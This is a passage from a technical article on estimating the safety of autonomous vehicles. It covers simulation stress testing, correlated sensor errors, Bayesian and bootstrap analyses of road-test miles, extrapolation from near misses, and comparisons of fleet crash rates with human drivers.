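Adaptive stress testing and the diffusion model each had 1,000 training runs before the test. In the same comparison, a simple car-following program crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs, so the commercial planner was far harder to make crash. The noise that caused the collisions found by adaptive stress testing was much less plausible than the diffusion model's noise, which was about as likely as that of ordinary runs. Warner and colleagues class four of the nine collisions in the diffusion test as physically unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and the other five as failures of the planner.

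They also looked for patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing and found that the noise sequences fell into three groups. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Replaying a typical sequence from each group caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Developers can use these patterns to decide what to fix, which they couldn't do from a failure probability alone.

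The study gives no failure probability. The 2,000 plain runs without a collision show only that the probability in this scenario is below about 0.15%. The 94.6% and 3.1% figures depend on the search methods and the altered noise, so they are not crash rates for the truck.

### The disturbance model decides the answer

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper limit on the noise of a real sensor, which they did not measure. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. But the model draws the noise separately in each time step, and a limit on the size of errors in single frames does not limit how long errors last.

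One sensor might have independent errors with a standard deviation of two metres, while a second has errors with a standard deviation of only one metre but a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames. Averaging removes less of the correlated noise, so over ten frames the standard deviation of the average error is about 0.63 metres for the first sensor and 0.85 metres for the second. A planner that smooths over a second of data therefore gets a less accurate estimate from the second sensor, even though that sensor meets the requirement in every frame.

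The assumed dependence between frames also affects which failures a search finds. Suppose a crash requires the position error to stay at two standard deviations for 20 frames. If the noise is independent between frames, this sequence is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely as one with no error. If the frame-to-frame correlation is 0.9, it is 0.018 times as likely. A search that rewards plausible disturbances will move away from this crash under independent noise and towards it under correlated noise.

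Importance sampling estimates the failure probability under the assumed model, so it cannot correct a wrong assumption about how misses depend on each other over time. For the example car, independent misses give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for five misses in a row. Plain simulation would need about 10¹² runs to estimate this to within 10%, while importance sampling with a proposal that misses 90% of frames needs only about 70. Under the bursty model, importance sampling gives 0.0066 after about 150 runs. Each estimate is accurate to 10% for its own model, but the two differ by a factor of 66 million.

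Engineers can make persistence part of the simulator's state. The random input in each frame is then whether the current burst continues, or how much the drift changes, and the weight is still a product of ratios. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* did this on a small scale, simulating a car that followed another vehicle to a red light while a two-state Markov chain made detections drop out. Each experiment had at least 30 runs, enough to reveal common timing effects but not rare ones. A set of 30 runs would miss an outcome with a 1% probability about 74% of the time.

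If the persistence λ is uncertain, engineers can also keep the simulated drives and recalculate only the weights. In the earlier example, the same 150 runs give a failure probability of 0.0041 for λ = 0.8, 0.0066 for λ = 0.9 and 0.0081 for λ = 0.95. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one figure with a 10% error. Reweighting works only if the proposal already produces the failures that matter under each value of λ.

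### From the simulator to the road

Even with a good model of sensor errors, a simulation must also model other road users accurately. In the left-turn study, Corso and colleagues had no driving data for this, so they assumed that another car brakes much harder than normal with probability 0.001 per step. At 0.18 seconds per step, this happens about once every three minutes. If real drivers braked this hard twice as often, a crash that needs three such steps would be eight times as likely as in the simulation.

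Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent body test vehicles in simulated traffic built from recordings of real driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more frequent, and weighting the results recovers the crash rate in normal traffic. The estimate is unbiased for the simulated traffic, so it applies to the road only if simulated drivers behave as real ones do, with the same frequencies. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also requires both individual behaviour and the overall mix of scenes to be realistic, and uses records of real crashes to guide its simulated ones.

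The test by Liu and colleagues is for cars whose systems work as intended. It amplifies other drivers' actions and looks for bad decisions, not runs of missed detections. A car could therefore do well in it and still have a monitor that fails in long bursts. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a search only for extreme behaviour will miss many important failures.

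Engineers can't check a simulated probability of 10⁻⁶ directly, but they can check the frequent events it is built from. A simulator should reproduce how often other cars cut in, how long gaps in detection last and how often the monitor raises an alarm, all of which are common enough to measure on ordinary drives. A simulator that matches these measurements may still get rare combinations wrong, for example by treating heavy spray and sudden braking as independent when they occur together on the road.

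## What test miles show when failures are correlated

Testing on public roads removes the need to model fog, sensor noise or other drivers, but interpreting the results still requires a model of how failures depend on one another, because this determines how much can be concluded from a given number of miles.

### The distance needed if miles are independent

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, compared test driving with the record of human drivers in *Driving to Safety*. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and the 32,719 people who died on their roads in 2013 correspond to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a car causes a fatality in any given mile with probability b, independently of other miles. It then drives n miles without one with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when:

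n = ln(20) / b ≈ 3/b

For b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same claim about injuries would require about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

The 95% confidence in such a test does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with a group of systems of which only 20% meet the safety target. If the test passes half of the good systems and 5% of the bad ones, about 29% of the systems that pass are bad.

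Each fatality during the test raises the distance needed, to about 435 million miles after the first. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists larger published figures for showing that a car is better than human drivers: 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). It criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. After one fatality, for example, the normal approximation puts the 95% upper limit on the expected number at 2.6, while the exact limit is 4.7. But over RAND's 5 billion miles, a car 20% better than human drivers would cause about 43 fatalities, for which the two limits are close (54 and 55).

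### How correlation changes the calculation

The variance of a failure count includes the variance of each frame and the covariance of each frame with its neighbours on both sides. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and weakens geometrically with distance, the variance over n frames is:

n · x(1 − x) · [1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …)] = n · x(1 − x) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate. It is therefore n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 1,900 for the earlier 36,000 frames with x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9.

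A test without failures needs a different correction. In the two-state chain, a run of successes ends only when a burst begins, so the probability of n successes is about e^(−nx(1 − λ)). The required distance becomes 3/(x(1 − λ)), which is the distance required for independent failures multiplied by the average burst length. With λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 10, compared with 19 for the variance. The variance grows by more because one long burst adds many failures to the count, whereas the probability of a failure-free test depends only on how often bursts begin.

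Fatal miles would rarely persist like this in one car, since a fatal crash ends the trip, but they could across a fleet if a faulty software update reached every car. If 275 million miles were enough with independent failures, a λ of 0.9 would raise the requirement to 2.75 billion.

Engineers can avoid part of this correction by counting each burst as one event, as Berk and colleagues do with sensor errors. These bursts are rare and usually far apart, so the counts from separate long stretches of driving are nearly independent. This fails if the bursts themselves cluster in bad weather, so Berk and colleagues divide the test hours in proportion to the weather. For a region with 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow, a test of 19.2 million hours would include 2.9 million hours in rain and nearly a million in snow.

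### Resampling whole trips

The variance formula relies on the two-state chain. The block bootstrap treats each trip as a block and estimates the uncertainty without assuming any particular form of dependence within a trip. It has four steps.

1. Keep each trip whole, with its failures and its miles or frames.
2. Draw trips at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
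3. Calculate the failure rate of this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and use the spread of the rates as the uncertainty.

Suppose a monitor misses 10,000 of a million frames. The data come from 1,000 trips of 1,000 frames each, and all the misses fall in 100 trips, with 100 in each. Treating the frames as independent gives a standard error of 0.0001 for the miss rate of 0.01. Resampling trips gives about 0.00095, the standard error expected from 11,000 independent frames.

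Trips can also depend on one another. If the test lasted 50 days and the 100 bad trips were all the trips on five foggy days, engineers should resample days. The standard error is then 0.0042, and the million frames give about as precise an estimate as 550 independent frames would. Each block must last longer than the condition that links the failures, so longer-lasting conditions leave fewer blocks.

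The method doesn't work when the data contain no failures, because every resampled set then also has a failure rate of zero and the calculated uncertainty is zero. It is therefore suitable for missed frames, false alarms and minor collisions, but not for fatalities.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

Developers begin road tests with some evidence of safety, such as simulation results or a verified monitor. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results. A complete prior requires a judgement of how likely every possible rate is, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

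Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, a target well below the required bound b. The assessor also states the lowest rate that is physically possible, since tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the bound. For a test without fatalities, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above b. After n miles, approximately:

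confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)]

Zhao and colleagues take b as the human rate and set ε a hundred times lower. With θ = 0.9, the odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles. With θ = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9, and the test takes 476 million miles. The first test is shorter because the prior evidence already supplies most of the required confidence. That evidence therefore has to justify 90% confidence in a rate of about one fatality in 9 billion miles. Under this method, no amount of driving can support a bound below ε.

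A single fatality changes the result drastically. With θ = 0.9 and a physical minimum fatality rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the same method then requires about 1.6 billion miles. The worst-case prior now places the safe car at that minimum rate, where a fatality would be almost impossible. Raising the minimum to 10⁻¹² cuts the distance to about 0.9 billion miles, so the required distance depends noticeably on a minimum rate that few assessors could justify precisely.

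### Why failure-free miles can lower confidence

The method above still assumes that miles are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) removed this assumption by treating both x and λ as unknown, but they needed a full prior distribution for x. Their later paper requires only the two statements above, the prior probability that successive miles are negatively dependent (λ below x), and the prior probability φ that they are positively dependent (λ above x). Any remaining probability is assigned to independence.

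For a car with no failures, the worst case combines three possibilities:

- with probability θ, the car meets the goal ε;
- with probability 1 − θ − φ, its rate is just above b and its miles are independent;
- with probability φ, its rate is just above b and λ is 1, so a run of successes never ends.

Under the third possibility, a long test without failures is almost certain, however many miles it covers. The confidence is approximately:

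θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−bn) + φ]

Salako and Zhao's vehicle example uses a bound of 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows the formula's results for these values if θ is 0.9.

| Fatality-free miles | φ = 0 | φ = 1% | φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 million | 96.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| 500 million | 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
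| 30 billion | over 99.9% | 81.8% | 47.3% |
| 100 billion | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Confidence that the car meets the safety goal first rises, because miles without a fatality make it less likely that the car is unsafe with independent failures. Confidence later falls because even a car that meets the goal should have a fatality about every 10 billion miles. After 100 billion miles without one, a good car's luck is a less plausible explanation than something unrelated to safety. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test conditions may have been too easy or that the people checking the results may have overlooked failures.

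Confidence starts to fall after about 460 million miles with φ = 5% and 680 million with φ = 1%, slowly at first and steeply only after tens of billions of miles. The peak matters more in practice, because with φ = 5% confidence never exceeds about 94.5%, so an assessor who wants 95% cannot reach it by driving. Reaching 95% requires φ to start below about 4.5% when θ is 0.9.

In another example, Salako and Zhao consider software that has passed 100,000 tests without failure and has a target failure probability of 10⁻⁵. With no doubt about independence, the 99% upper bound on its failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With φ at only 0.35%, the bound is 0.1. Confidence in negative dependence makes almost no difference.

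If the system may be perfect, so that ε is 0, failure-free testing cannot eventually undermine confidence. Perfection remains a plausible explanation for success however long testing continues, and confidence rises towards about θ/(θ + φ), or 98.9% for θ = 0.9 and φ = 1%. Salako and Zhao apply this to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to contain no faults, but do not think it applies to cars that rely on machine learning.

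Taken literally, the third possibility means that λ is exactly 1, so a car whose first mile succeeds will never fail. Passengers on its next trip are safe even though x exceeds the bound. The falling confidence is about x, the average rate, not what this car will do next. It matters in practice only if the run of successes could end, for example when the fleet moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre. The model cannot represent that move because it keeps the dependence fixed. Salako and Zhao acknowledge this limit and suggest also studying the probability of future failure-free operation.

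### Isolated and clustered failures

Oddly, a few failures can prevent this decline in confidence. If a test contains both failures and successes, λ cannot be 1, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each additional failure greatly increases the miles needed.

If a car's failures in testing occur in successive miles, showing that it is safe takes still more driving than if they were isolated. Successive failures are evidence that λ is high, and an unsafe car with a high λ has longer gaps between bursts. Suppose a car's rate is 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. If its failures are independent, it has a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a failure. If λ is 0.5, failures come in bursts of two on average and the bursts are twice as far apart, so the chance is 22%. Ruling out this failure rate with the same confidence would then take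 600 million miles.

Under some prior beliefs, the conservative confidence stays at zero however far the car drives. This happens if the failures are isolated and φ is at least θ, or if they are clustered and the assessor's prior confidence in negative dependence is at least θ.

When assessors apply the model to a fleet, they can define the "next mile" after a failure as the same car's next mile or as whichever mile another car drives at that moment. The first definition captures a fault in one car's sensors, and the second captures a regional storm. Assessors have to choose before they look at the data, because the number of consecutive failures depends on the definition.

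### A separate rate for each operating condition

Some miles are also more dangerous than others. Suppose heavy rain makes up 10% of a car's future miles but only 1% of its 275 million fatality-free test miles. The 2.75 million rainy test miles show only that the fatality rate in rain is below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Rain alone could therefore contribute up to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile to the overall rate, ten times the human rate, and still be consistent with the test results.

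Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that a single accident rate for mixed conditions can make predictions too optimistic. His alternative gives each operating condition its own prior for the accident rate and uses another distribution for the uncertain share of miles in each condition. Test miles update both.

He illustrates this with five conditions and 500 accident-free test miles. The accident rates are per mile and deliberately high.

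| Condition | Expected share before | Accident rate before | Test miles | Expected share after | Accident rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0022 |

The expected rate fell in every condition, but the overall expected rate rose from 0.00229 to 0.00245 because the test shifted the expected mix towards the worst condition. The probability that the overall rate was below 0.002 was 41% before the test. Afterwards it was 36% in Popov's model, which separates the conditions, 56% in a Bayesian model with a single rate, and 54% in conservative Bayesian inference. Conservative Bayesian inference was therefore more optimistic than Popov's model. But with two accidents in the 500 miles, the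 confidence from conservative Bayesian inference dropped to 0.003%, and Popov doubts that a method this sensitive is useful in practice.

His model is pessimistic only because the expected mix changed. If the expected shares had stayed as they were before the test, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.00195. His update treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. That is wrong if engineers deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, in which case they should estimate the future mix from other data. The general point still holds, because a single rate cannot show that the mix has changed.

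Popov still assumes that miles driven in the same condition are independent. A drive through one fog bank would count as many separate trials, even though the same fog might cause every failure in it. He proposes modelling the car's moves between conditions as a Markov or semi-Markov process, but leaves this to later work.

He also assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent, so good results in rain are no evidence about the rate in snow. A single-rate model makes the opposite assumption, that a mile in rain is as much evidence about snow as a mile in snow. The truth is probably in between, because one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions.

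Zhao and colleagues address a related problem with two rates, one for a city where the car has been tested and one for a city where it has not. After 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, the car needs no testing in the second if the assessor is certain that the second is no more dangerous. It needs about 19 million miles there if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if 80% sure. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million driven in the first city because the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the car met the engineering goal in the first city, but has only the weaker comparison between the cities to rely on for the second.

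### The case for simpler models

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that changing road conditions and software updates can violate the assumption that failures occur independently across miles at a constant rate. They keep the assumption because it is simple, allows comparison with RAND's result and is, in their view, an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. They also suggest that a monitor without machine learning might keep the overall failure rate steady while the driving function changes.

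The last argument is weak. Terrosi and colleagues found that their unchanged monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after further training of the driving function. Zhao and colleagues themselves call the constant rate only a first approximation, because retraining changes the failures the monitor has to handle.

The case for assuming independence is stronger when the unit is a fatal crash. A burst of 50 missed frames can cause at most a few crashes and usually causes none, so dependence within a trip largely disappears from the crash count. Dependence between trips remains, through weather, software versions and the choice of test routes. Popov concedes that a large fleet's average mix of conditions may be stable enough to treat as constant, though he doubts this for early deployment. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence sometimes makes little difference and sometimes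 far too much, and advise checking each case.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Fatal crashes are too rare for most tests, but close passes are common. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. Engineers record how close the car came to other road users, choose a threshold such as two metres, and study how far the gap fell below it. Under broad conditions, the excess y beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

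P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A contact corresponds to an excess of two metres.

If a fleet has 100 encounters closer than two metres in a million miles and σ is 0.25 metres, the predicted contact rate depends on ξ.

| ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in contact | Miles per contact |
|---|---|---|
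| −0.1 | 0.0000001 | 98 billion |
| 0 | 0.00034 | 30 million |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 3.6 million |

With 100 independent encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with all three rows. The extrapolation can estimate the crash rate without a crash count, but the estimate may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Clustering affects this calculation because one encounter lasts for many frames. The extremal index η measures it. If F is the probability that a single frame stays above a very small gap, then over n frames, for large n:

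P(no frame crosses the threshold) ≈ F^(nη)

The index η lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means extreme frames occur singly, as they would if independent, and 1/η is the average number of extreme frames in a cluster. For rare misses in the two-state chain, η is 1 − λ, so a persistence of λ = 0.9 gives η = 0.1 and clusters that average ten frames. A failure-free test must cover 1/η times the distance it would need if frames were independent.

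Engineers estimate the extremal index η by grouping extreme frames into clusters and dividing the number of clusters by the number of extreme frames. A cluster ends when no extreme frame occurs for, say, ten seconds. If 100 encounters contain 1,000 frames below two metres, η is 0.1. Treating the frames as 1,000 separate encounters would overestimate the contact rate tenfold and make the estimate of the tail shape parameter ξ look about three times more precise than it is. The usual remedy is to keep only the closest frame of each encounter. If the gap used to separate clusters is too short, it splits a single encounter into several.

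The theory assumes that near misses and crashes belong to the same tail, but this assumption can fail when the car has a safety monitor. Suppose that once in ten million miles the car hits a pedestrian whom neither the driving function nor the monitor detects. This adds 0.1 contacts per million miles, three times the rate in the table's middle row, and these crashes can happen without a series of near misses beforehand. A long record of well-handled close passes is therefore only weak evidence about conditions in which the monitor fails to detect a hazard, though it is good evidence about braking distances.

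### Crash rates from cars in service

Crash rates for cars in regular service are usually compared with a human benchmark. In a December 2025 discussion on the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list, Koopman (2025) listed several ways such comparisons can mislead. The baseline may be selective, such as one that counts only paid insurance claims, or a car's record in low-risk conditions may be compared with human averages that include high-risk ones. He called RAND's 2016 calculation dated, but a reply defended its conclusion that test driving could not show with any reasonable confidence that automated cars are safer in terms of fatalities or injuries per mile.

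The mismatch in conditions can reverse a safety comparison. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles on easy roads and eight on hard ones, and drive the same number of miles on each, so they average five. A robotaxi that stays on easy roads and has three crashes per million miles appears 40% safer than human drivers, but its crash rate is 50% higher than theirs on those roads.

Correlation between failures affects the margin of error. If a fleet has 60 crashes in 60 million miles and the crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 46 to 77. If the variance of the weekly counts is twice their mean, the interval widens to about 38 to 82. Readers can't tell which interval is right from a published total. To check whether crashes cluster, they need the date, city and software version of each crash, and the miles driven broken down the same way.

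Even a correct interval for the crash rate covers only crashes. The San Francisco power failure stopped Waymo cars across the city at once, but a car that only blocks a junction doesn't count towards that rate.
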